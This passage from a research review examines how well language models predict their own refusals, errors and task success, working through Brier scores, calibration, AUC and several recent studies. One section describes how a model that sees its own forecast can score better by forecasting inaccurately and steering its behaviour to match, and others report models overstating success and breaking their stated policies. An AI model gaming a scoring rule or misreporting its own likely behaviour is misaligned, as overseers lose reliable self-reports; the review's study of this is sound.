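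If a model can see its own forecast when it acts, the forecast could be accurate only because the model followed it. Collecting the forecast and the behaviour in the same conversation therefore tests whether the model does what it said it would do, not whether it can predict its behaviour.

### The Brier score and skill

An example with 100 requests shows how the main measures differ. Researchers ask a model how likely it is to refuse each request, then send it each request once, each time in a new conversation.

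| Forecast chance of refusal | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| 10% | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| All requests | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The Brier score is the average squared error that Bago d'Uva and colleagues used for survival forecasts. If *pᵢ* is the forecast for request *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, then

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

The model's forecast was on the wrong side of 50% for 12 of the 100 requests, and each of those adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the total. The other 88 add 0.1² = 0.01 each. The total is 10.6, and dividing it by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.106. A perfect score is 0.

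By itself, 0.106 doesn't show whether the model did well, because rare behaviour is easy to forecast. Someone who knew only that the model refuses 20% of these requests could say 20% every time and score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is also the variance of the outcomes. The Brier skill score uses this as the benchmark:

skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ [*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)],

where *ȳ* is the base rate. Here it is 1 − 0.106/0.16 = 0.34, so the model's forecasts removed about a third of the error left by the base rate. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a negative score means that the base rate would have done better. The survival forecasts scored −0.31.

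The survival respondents couldn't have known this benchmark in advance. For a model, researchers can measure the base rate on one set of requests and use it as the benchmark for another.

Skill also depends on the mix of requests. If researchers added 100 harmless requests, and the model correctly gave each a 0% chance of refusal, its skill would rise from 0.34 to 0.41 even though its predictions for the original 100 had not improved.

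Zeng and colleagues also report a "skill" score, but they use a difference instead of a ratio. They measure how much the model's score improves on that of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer or the average rate. In the example, this would give 0.16 − 0.106 = 0.054, compared with 0.34 for the ratio. The difference must be small when the simple rule already does well. In their example of prompt edits, always predicting "no change" is 95% accurate, so even a perfect forecaster can have a skill of only 0.05.

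### Splitting up the error

Bias is the average forecast minus the base rate. The model's average forecast was 26%, so its bias was +0.06, meaning it overstated how often it would refuse. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a forecaster can have no bias and still be wrong about every request.

The Yates decomposition, which the psychologist J. Frank Yates published in 1982, splits the Brier score into five parts:

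Brier score = variance of outcomes + bias² − 2 × covariance + minimum forecast variance + noise.

The variance of outcomes is 0.16, and bias² is 0.0036. The covariance measures how closely forecasts and outcomes vary together. The average forecast was 66% for the requests the model refused and 16% for those it answered. The difference, 0.50, is the discrimination slope, and multiplying it by the variance of outcomes gives a covariance of 0.08.

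A forecaster has to vary its forecasts to separate the two groups at all. The least variance that gives a gap of 0.50 is the slope times the covariance, or 0.04. The forecasts actually had a variance of 0.1024. The remaining 0.0624 is the noise term, which comes from differences between forecasts among the refused requests and among the answered ones. Adding the parts gives

0.16 + 0.0036 − 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.0624 = 0.106.

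Even a forecaster with perfectly accurate probabilities would have some noise. Suppose the model's forecasts had been 70% instead of 90%, and 7.5% instead of 10%, matching how often it refused in each group. The noise term would still be 0.038, because some requests with a 70% chance of refusal get an answer. The decomposition shows how widely forecasts varied among requests with the same outcome, but not how much of that variation the forecaster could have avoided.

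### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers put similar forecasts into groups and compare each group's average forecast, *p̄*, with how often the outcome occurred, *ȳ*:

calibration error = Σ (group size ÷ *n*) × |*p̄* − *ȳ*|.

In the example, the gap is 0.20 for the 20% of requests with 90% forecasts and 0.025 for the 80% with 10% forecasts. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.06. The 0.025 gap could be chance, but a model with a true 90% chance of refusing each of 20 requests would be very unlikely to refuse only 14.

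A model can have zero calibration error without distinguishing one request from another. If the behaviour occurs in 20% of requests, a forecast of 20% for every request is perfectly calibrated. Calibration error also depends on how researchers group the forecasts. With only a few forecasts in each group, random variation looks like miscalibration.

The calibration error also depends on whether researchers compare the predicted probability of refusal with how often the model refuses, or its confidence in its forecasts with how often they are right. Gondil asked for a yes-or-no forecast and then for confidence in it, and studies of that kind usually group answers by confidence. In the example, the model was 90% confident in all 100 forecasts, and 88 were right. That gives a calibration error of only 0.02, because the model was overconfident when it forecast refusals and slightly underconfident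 when it forecast answers, and the two errors mostly cancel out. An overseer who cared about refusals would miss the larger error in the refusal forecasts.

Correcting calibration can improve a forecast only by a limited amount. Replacing 90% with 70%, and 10% with 7.5%, would lower the Brier score from 0.106 to 0.098. Bago d'Uva and colleagues found a squared calibration error of 0.064 for the survival forecasts, so correcting every answer after the fact would have lowered the forecasts' Brier score from 0.259 to about 0.195. That is barely better than the 0.198 from predicting the base rate for everyone, because most corrected answers would have been close to 73% and would have done little to distinguish one person from another.

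### Telling refusals from answers

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen answered one, counting ties as half. The curve shows how the true and false alarm rates change as we lower the forecast needed to raise an alarm.

Pairing each of the 20 refused requests with each of the 80 answered ones gives 1,600 pairs. The refused request had the higher forecast in 1,036 pairs, the same forecast in 528 and a lower one in 36. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (1,036 + 264)/1,600 = 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.58 for the survival forecasts.

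AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The model would still have scored 0.81 if it had said 2% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%. An overseer who took those lower numbers literally would have expected almost no refusals. Easy cases raise AUC, and adding the 100 harmless requests would bring it to 0.92.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, has two measures for yes-or-no forecasts. The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, here 14/20 = 0.70. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted refusal, here 6/80 = 0.075. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is

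*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−1.44) = 1.96.

Higher values mean better separation, and 0 means none. The criterion measures a leaning towards one answer:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)] = −½ (0.52 − 1.44) = +0.46.

This model's criterion is positive because refusals are rare, so a sensible forecaster predicts few of them. Gondil interprets a positive criterion as a bias towards predicting compliance and a negative one as a bias towards predicting refusal, but this model predicted 20 refusals and made 20, and its stated probabilities were too high on average. Comparing the predicted number of refusals with the actual number is a simpler way to see whether a model predicts too many.

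High sensitivity (*d*′) doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Gondil found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a *d*′ of 3.29 but was right only 80.0% of the time, because it predicted too many refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a lower *d*′, 2.40, but was right 88.9% of the time.

*d*′ also ignores the model's confidence, and it becomes infinite if the hit rate reaches 100% while some false alarms remain. Its usual interpretation assumes that signal strength follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of request. A *d*′ of 1.96 would then correspond to an AUC of 0.92, but the example's AUC is only 0.81 because the model used two forecasts, which left many ties. Researchers therefore shouldn't convert one study's *d*′ into an AUC to compare it with another study's AUC.

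### Choosing between the measures

The table compares the model's original forecasts with a corrected version and with a forecaster that always says 20%.

| Measure | Original: 90% or 10% | Corrected: 70% or 7.5% | Always 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.098 | 0.160 |
| Brier skill score | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Bias | +0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
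| *d*′ | 1.96 | 1.96 | undefined |
| Yates noise term | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0 |

Only the Brier score and the skill score rank all three forecasters correctly. Bias and calibration error don't distinguish the corrected forecasts from the constant ones, and the noise term ranks the constant forecaster first. AUC doesn't distinguish the original forecasts from the corrected ones. For single outcomes, the Brier score and its base-rate benchmark are therefore the best starting point, with calibration and AUC to show what went wrong. None of these measures accounts for one kind of mistake doing more harm than another.

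When the outcome is a rate, researchers can score forecasts by their squared error against the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar mainly use the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions, which shows whether a model forecasts higher rates where a behaviour is more common, even if all its forecasts are too low. A constant forecast has no defined correlation, so they score it as zero. They also report bias and the average size of the errors, because a model could have a perfect correlation while forecasting a tenth of the true rate everywhere.

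### Why honest probabilities score best

Squaring the errors may look arbitrary, but it removes a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a refusal is 70%. If researchers scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, saying 70% would give an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 100% would give only 0.30. With squared errors, a forecaster who believes *q* and says *p* expects an error of

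*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Saying 70% now gives an expected error of 0.21, while saying 100% still gives 0.30.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Developers use a version of the logarithmic score to train language models to predict text. The logarithmic score would be awkward for survival forecasts, because one person who gave a 100% chance of living to 75 and died earlier would make the group's average infinitely bad.

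Proper scoring rules are useful for judging forecasts even when the forecaster doesn't care about the score. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that this also holds for any statistical model, because only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score.

*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* also notes that this makes such rules suitable for training models as well as testing them.

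A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in a forecaster that wants a good score. Economists can pay experimental subjects according to such a rule and assume that they prefer more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a similar assumption about a language model's preferences is hard to justify, and that it is difficult to offer a model a credible reward.

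One study asked models for the probability that a patient had a given condition, with and without telling them that squared error would determine their score. Mentioning the score changed the answers of GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the same question did. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed much more. The stability of GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers doesn't show that the models were honest. They may already have been giving their best estimates, or the mention of a score may have had no effect.

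Training adjusts a model towards outputs that score well, so the score can matter without any assumption about what the model wants. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models to state their confidence using a version of the Brier score, and proves that the best response under this score is the available confidence level closest to the true chance of being correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies proper scoring rules in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs.

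A bad score doesn't show why a forecast failed. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast world events, distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. A forecaster has an information gap when it hasn't gathered all the relevant evidence, and a reporting gap when the probability it states differs from what its evidence supports. A model that forecasts no refusals and then refuses often could have either problem.

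Scoring can reward an inaccurate forecast if the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a model can read its own forecast, and its chance of refusing is 20% plus half of that forecast. A forecast of 40% would match its actual chance of refusing and have an expected squared error of 0.24. If it forecast 0%, its chance of refusing would fall to 20% and its expected squared error to 0.20. The inaccurate forecast scores better because it makes the behaviour more predictable.

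Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule rewards it in some cases. When the outcome is yes-or-no and the forecast has only a limited influence on it, they could design rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they liked, but they proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Testing the behaviour in a new conversation usually avoids the problem, but a forecast can still affect the outcome if an overseer reads it and changes the model's task.

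## Predicting refusals

Gondil tested four models on ten topics, including weapons, hacking, fraud and hate speech. For each topic he used five clearly safe requests, five edgy but benign, ten borderline, five likely harmful and five clearly harmful. The clearly harmful ones came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Counting paraphrases, each model made 900 forecasts and gave 900 replies, with somewhat more for Llama 3.1 405B. An automated classifier labelled each reply as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted full and partial refusals together.

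| Model | Accuracy | *d*′ | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | 0.216 |

These accuracies depend partly on how often each model refused. Sonnet 4 refused about 26% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%, as calculated from *d*′, the criterion and the number of errors. A forecaster who always predicted an answer would have been right 74% of the time for Sonnet 4 and 60% for GPT-5.2. Each model's own predictions had a little over 70% fewer errors than that. By this measure the two models did about equally well, and GPT-5.2's accuracy was lower mostly because it refused more often.

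### Why Llama was so often wrong

Nearly all of Llama's errors were false alarms. It correctly predicted its response to 98.9% of the requests it consistently refused but only 68.7% of those it consistently answered. Gondil's figures for Llama are not fully consistent. The *d*′ and criterion imply that Llama predicted refusal for 22% of the requests it answered, while the 68.7% accuracy implies about 31%.

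With the same *d*′ but no bias towards either answer, Llama would have had a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It would then have been right 95% of the time, about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Llama could tell the two kinds of request apart, but it predicted refusal at too low a level of harm.

Researchers could correct exaggerated survival forecasts afterwards, but they can't do this with yes-or-no forecasts unless they have another way to tell doubtful cases from clear ones. Confidence ratings could have helped, but Llama's predictions were less accurate when its confidence was higher. The last column below is calculated from the other two and each model's overall accuracy.

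| Model | Share of forecasts with confidence 5 out of 5 | Accuracy of those forecasts | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 76.3% | about 94% |

Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings were the most useful, and Gondil bases his proposal to send the less confident cases to human reviewers on them. Reviewing GPT-5.2's less confident forecasts would catch few of its mistakes, because it gave the top rating to most of its forecasts, including 80% of the wrong ones.

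The calibration errors depend on how Gondil turned ratings from 1 to 5 into probabilities. He doesn't give the conversion, but the published numbers fit one in which 5 means 100% and 4 means 80%. A model that used 5 to mean "fairly sure" would look overconfident under that conversion.

### What counts as a refusal

When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, and the Claude models' accuracy fell by at least 15 percentage points. Llama's only fell from 80.0% to 79.7%, because Llama tends to either refuse outright or comply.

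A drop that large means that at least about four-fifths of GPT-5.2's refusals were partial. Under the strict definition, it therefore refused less than a tenth of the time, so always predicting an answer would have been right more than 90% of the time. The forecasts look good when partial refusals count as refusals, but they do much worse than this constant guess under the strict definition.

Gondil asked models whether they would refuse, without saying whether a partial refusal counted. Some of the measured accuracy therefore depends on whether a model's answer happened to match his definition of refusal. He checked the classifier on 100 examples, but the perfect agreement he reports covers only clearly safe requests, where partial refusals are unlikely.

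### Requests with uncertain outcomes

Accuracy fell sharply on requests that a model refused in some versions and answered in others. It was 78% to 79% for Sonnet 4.5, 75% for Sonnet 4, 66% to 69% for GPT-5.2 and 56% to 67% for Llama.

When a request had a mixed outcome, the model refused one or two of its three versions, so the same forecast for all three could be right at most two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 was right about that often. The Claude models did better, which suggests that their forecasts reflected differences in wording that affected the replies, although each had fewer than 40 such requests.

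Gondil also reports that *d*′ drops by 40% to 75% on uncertain requests. For GPT-5.2 it falls from 1.78 to 0.51. But the 1.78 comes from requests that GPT-5.2 refused at most 20% of the time, which means never, because each request got only three replies. Without refusals there is no hit rate, so the 1.78 doesn't measure discrimination. Gondil's correction for extreme values adds 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the refusals, which sets the missing hit rate to 50% and makes *d*′ depend only on false alarms. GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted a refusal for 3.6% of these requests, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.8. Forecasts are less accurate on uncertain requests, but the reported fall in *d*′ isn't good evidence of how much less.

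### "Borderline" and "likely harmful"

Sonnet 4's forecasts were wrong for 20.7% of the likely harmful requests and 9.0% of the borderline ones. Gondil found this surprising, but he had assigned the labels himself, and the model's behaviour didn't match them. The model refused 57% of the likely harmful requests and only 0.3% of the borderline ones, so the likely harmful requests were the ones whose outcome was uncertain.

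The 9.0% is arguably the stranger figure, because predicting that Sonnet 4 would answer every borderline request would have been wrong just 0.3% of the time. Sonnet 4 expected to refuse requests that it then answered.

Gondil doesn't compare the models with an outsider who sees the same request, or with a rule based on harm level, but his figures can be used to estimate how such a rule would have done. He doesn't say which model the 0.3% and 57% describe, but they match Sonnet 4's total of about 236 refusals if it refused every clearly harmful request and answered every safe or benign one. Suppose an outsider predicts that the model will refuse anything likely or clearly harmful and answer everything else. The table reconstructs the counts from the published percentages.

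| Requests | Replies | Refusals | Sonnet 4's errors | The rule's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, benign or clearly harmful | 450 | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| Borderline | 300 | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| Likely harmful | 150 | 85 | 31 | 65 |
| All | 900 | 236 | 63 | 66 |

The rule is right 92.7% of the time and Sonnet 4 was right 93.0% of the time. The rule's *d*′ would be about 3.8, higher than Sonnet 4's 3.51. Someone who knew only the harm label could have predicted Sonnet 4's behaviour about as accurately as it did. Most of the accuracy comes from the choice of requests, since five-sixths of them belong to groups in which Sonnet 4 nearly always did the same thing.

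The rule is also better than Sonnet 4's confidence ratings at identifying which forecasts are reliable. If the outsider made no forecast for likely harmful requests, the rule would cover 83% of all requests, with one error in 750 forecasts. Sonnet 4's most confident forecasts covered 65% of requests, and 3.6% of those forecasts were wrong.

Sonnet 4's forecasts still added information beyond the harm level, as people's survival forecasts did beyond their medical records. Among the 150 likely harmful requests, the rule was right 57% of the time and Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time. An outsider who used Sonnet 4's forecasts for these requests and the rule for all others would have made 32 errors instead of 66. The forecasts may not have added anything beyond the text of the requests, because another reader might also have beaten 57% on these 150.

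Gondil concludes that safety training gives models partial access to their own representations of harm. That may be right, but the models may just have recognised harmful requests without drawing on anything about themselves. All four models saw the same requests, so he could test this with his existing data by scoring GPT-5.2's forecasts against Sonnet 4's replies and the reverse. If each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself, recognising harmful requests would be enough to explain the results. Blandfort and Pawar made comparisons of this kind, but they didn't test refusals of harmful requests.

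### What outsiders can predict

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained a separate classifier to predict from a question's wording alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it. The classifier was correct on about 76% of 985 hand-labelled questions. Gondil's models all predicted their own refusals more accurately, but the questions and models were different, so the gap doesn't show that self-prediction works better.

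A request's wording also gives some indication of which outcomes are uncertain. Larsen used eight surface features, such as the number of words and of obviously sensitive terms, to predict which requests would get inconsistent replies from Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUC of 0.73. Replies tended to be more consistent when requests contained words like "bomb" or "hack", and less consistent when requests were several sentences long. Larsen describes this analysis as exploratory.

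An outsider with access to the model's internal calculations has more information to base a forecast on. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network, on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe used only the numbers present after the model had read a prompt and before it wrote anything. It made a forecast only when its confidence passed a threshold chosen to make it right at least 90% of the time. On a mix of malicious and benign prompts, it made a forecast for 83%, and more than 90% of those forecasts were correct.

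Despite the paper's title, the model made no forecast in this experiment. The probe's success shows that the model contained information that predicted its refusals, but not that the model could have reported it. Ashok and May had also told the model to refuse malicious requests, so the probe may have detected malice rather than a decision to refuse.

A comparison with text features can help separate these possibilities. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a different kind of refusal, in which a small model declines because it doesn't know the answer. A probe found a signal of refusal beyond what the prompt's features provided. But the signal mostly marked the words the model tends to use to open a refusal, especially "as". The paper interprets the signal as a late commitment to that opening rather than general self-knowledge.

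When a model reasons at length before replying, whether it will refuse may not yet be settled when someone asks for a forecast. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied four such open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). When they fixed the text of the reasoning, the final outcome varied much less from run to run. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. A forecast made before that sentence is written can at best give the right probability of refusal.

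### Asking for a rule instead of a forecast

A model can also state its policy for a whole category of requests. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) prompted four models to state their policies on 45 categories of harm, then tested them on individual prompts. Consistency scores ranged from 0.245 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.800 for OpenAI's o4-mini, where 1 is perfect. In most violations, the model complied with a request even though its stated policy was to refuse without exception. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 stated an absolute rule against religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism.

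These results look far worse than Gondil's, partly because the task is harder. The model has to forecast its replies to requests it hasn't seen. Most of the harmful prompts were also versions of others rewritten in dialect, with misspellings or in another language, and the models refused these much less often. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but 23% of the rewritten prompts.

The consistency score is also a poor measure of self-prediction. All the violations came from one set of harmful prompts, for which Mittal's scoring treats every kind of stated policy, absolute or with exceptions, as a prediction of refusal. A model that refuses more therefore scores better, regardless of the policy it stated. The score for o4-mini also leaves out 13 categories for which the model gave no usable policy, and counts prompts blocked by the hosting company's filter as the model's refusals.

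*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of a persuasion technique, asked Claude Opus 5 to write questions that it would refuse. This produced far fewer usable questions than generating them from a few examples and applying the same screening. Writing such a question is harder than judging one, so the result doesn't contradict Gondil's. The refusals also differed from his. Two AI raters examined 60 of them and agreed that in 53 the model declined because it would have been guessing. A rule based on harm level would be little help in predicting those refusals, so they are a better test of whether a model knows its own limits.

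## Predicting errors and the effect of prompt changes

Research on whether models can predict their own errors goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues asked models for the probability that they knew the answer to a question. These probabilities helped predict which questions the models would get right. Later researchers also adopted a check from that work in which the model judges whether an answer it has already given is correct. This check can fail badly on newer models. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested it on questions about tables, and across three models it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.61. For a Gemini model, the check scored 0.51, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.81.

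Newer studies collect forecasts about whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem. An AI agent, a model that works in steps and uses software tools, may spend hours on one such task.

### Overconfident forecasts of success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher chances to the tasks they went on to solve. Barkan and colleagues switched off the private reasoning some models do before replying, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before giving its forecast.

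Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models lower their forecasts after failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, and the model could solve about half the tasks. A correct solution earned $1 and a failure cost $1. All the models continued to forecast success more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits, but its stated chances of success changed much less than its choices did. The researchers attribute this to caution about risk, since Sonnet did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve.

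*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 larger programming tasks, each requiring changes to about four files. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | AUC before | AUC after |
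|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the model's estimates and may have made them worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the reader more confident. For one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began, and warned that the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting. After reading the code, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

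A statistical correction reduced the calibration error in GPT-5.2 Codex's later estimates to just 0.01. But their AUC was 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates must lie close to 35%, and an overseer would learn little more from them than from the base rate. The corrected survival forecasts had the same weakness.

Forecasts can be much further off on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After unsuitable problems were excluded, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% on these and resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50% and the 0.093 by always stating the base rate.

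Most of that error came from consistent overestimation. Subtracting the average overestimate of 51 points from every forecast would lower the Brier score to about 0.087, slightly better than the base rate, though nobody could have known this correction in advance. The choice of problems probably made the overestimation look worse. If a model's forecasts contain random errors, selecting only problems with high forecasts favours those whose chances it has overestimated.

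The forecasts did help to rank the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model resolved four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of resolving, and five of the other 70. Those nine successes are few, and they were not independent, since one argument settled two related problems and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues also didn't fix how much effort the model spent on each problem, so it could have worked harder on the ones it rated highly, which would have helped to make its forecasts come true.

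Agents err in the other direction about time, overestimating how long tasks will take them. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs without a time limit. The forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were too long for 83% of tasks and typically wrong by a factor of 3.8. The figures were 66% and 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 63% and 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

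The forecasts rose almost in proportion to the actual times. Sol's were about three times the actual times on average, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. But the tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to research projects lasting hours, so an outsider could also have guessed which would take longer.

### Forecasts partway through a task

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's forecasts improve as it sees how its work is going. Five models searched the web to answer difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

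Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change, such as "let me try a different approach", and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the outcome if it later abandons that line. Some of what decides success may not have happened yet when the forecast is made, which would limit any forecaster.

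Results from programming tasks are no more encouraging. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates usually fell as the work progressed, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work itself and found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on.

The length of a run can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studied a small agent in three simulated environments. A formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86. Later steps came disproportionately from failed runs, so an agent whose confidence simply fell over time would have seemed to foresee its failures. Comparing different attempts at the same task at the same step removes this problem.

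### The nine questions

A model needs a rough estimate of a task's difficulty to predict whether it will succeed, but predicting the effect of a prompt change requires information about how it responds to particular words. Zeng and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction, along with several others, in a benchmark of nine questions, which they gave to 18 models in five rounds of 100 examples each. The examples came from four public datasets covering school mathematics, programming, potentially harmful requests and social stereotypes.

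| Question to the model | What researchers measure | Simple rule to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | Whether the usual answer changes | The more common outcome |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | How often answers to the two versions differ | The average rate |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | The edit that changes it most often | The most common choice |
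| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | The part whose removal changes it most often | The most common choice |
| Can you write an edit that would change your answer? | Whether the answer changes | A score of zero |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | How often the answer is correct | The average rate |
| How confident were you when you answered this? | The confidence stated with the answer | The average confidence |
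| How likely is your output to have this feature? | How often the feature appears | The average rate |
| What will you output? | Similarity to the actual output | A score of zero |

Most of the simple rules rely only on the model's usual behaviour. A model whose answer changes in five of 100 cases can score 0.95 by always forecasting "no change". If it instead correctly forecasts three of the five changes but also forecasts three that don't happen, it still makes five mistakes and scores 0.95, even though its forecasts now partly distinguish the edits that change its answer from those that don't.

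Zeng and colleagues' skill score can't distinguish these two forecasters either, because both do only as well as the simple rule and so score zero. Forecasts with zero skill can therefore still contain useful information, as people's survival forecasts did.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly below zero. These models had no special training on such questions, though such training can raise scores. More capable models weren't consistently better. Several smaller models showed more skill than some leading ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer. This may be partly because leading models change their answers less often, which leaves less room to improve on always predicting "no change".

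The average of 0.147 is hard to interpret. The rule scores zero on the two questions that ask a model to write text, so all of the model's score on them counts as skill. An average of 0.66 on those two and zero on the other seven would produce 0.147. Zeng and colleagues note that these two questions dominate the averages of the open models they ran. But they collected only one reply to each prompt for this comparison, so most measured rates could only be 0% or 100%, which can make good forecasts look worse than they are.

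The wording of the questions doesn't seem to explain the low skill. Zeng and colleagues tested six leading models on three reworded versions of five of the questions, and the average score changed by no more than 0.02.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

In one of the mathematics problems, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. The edited version adds "In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb", which would make the total 622. Zeng and colleagues gave the edited problem to three models ten times each. In a separate conversation, they showed each model both versions and asked whether its answer would differ.

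| Model | Runs in which the answer changed to 622 | Forecast | Forecast correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | No change | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | No change | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | No change | Yes |

All three models predicted that they would rely on the arithmetic, explaining that the added figure contradicted it. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini solved the edited problem, they noticed the contradiction but usually used the added figure instead of the calculated one. The added sentence may have looked like a trap in the forecasting question because it was the only difference between two prompts shown together. In the edited problem alone, it could pass for an instruction about which figure to use.

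Opus's forecast was right because its usual answer stayed the same. But it gave the same forecast for the same reason as the two models that were wrong, so its success is not evidence that it was better at predicting its own behaviour.

A different mistake seems to explain the coding case described earlier, in which Opus 4.7 forecast 92% and the measured rate was 20%. The task was to find how deeply the parentheses in a piece of text are nested. To keep track of the deepest level so far, a program can call a built-in function named *max* or use an "if" statement. Opus described *max* as the usual choice and the "if" statement as an alternative, but then mostly used the "if" statement. Its forecast seems to describe what programmers usually write, which was a poor guide to its own code.

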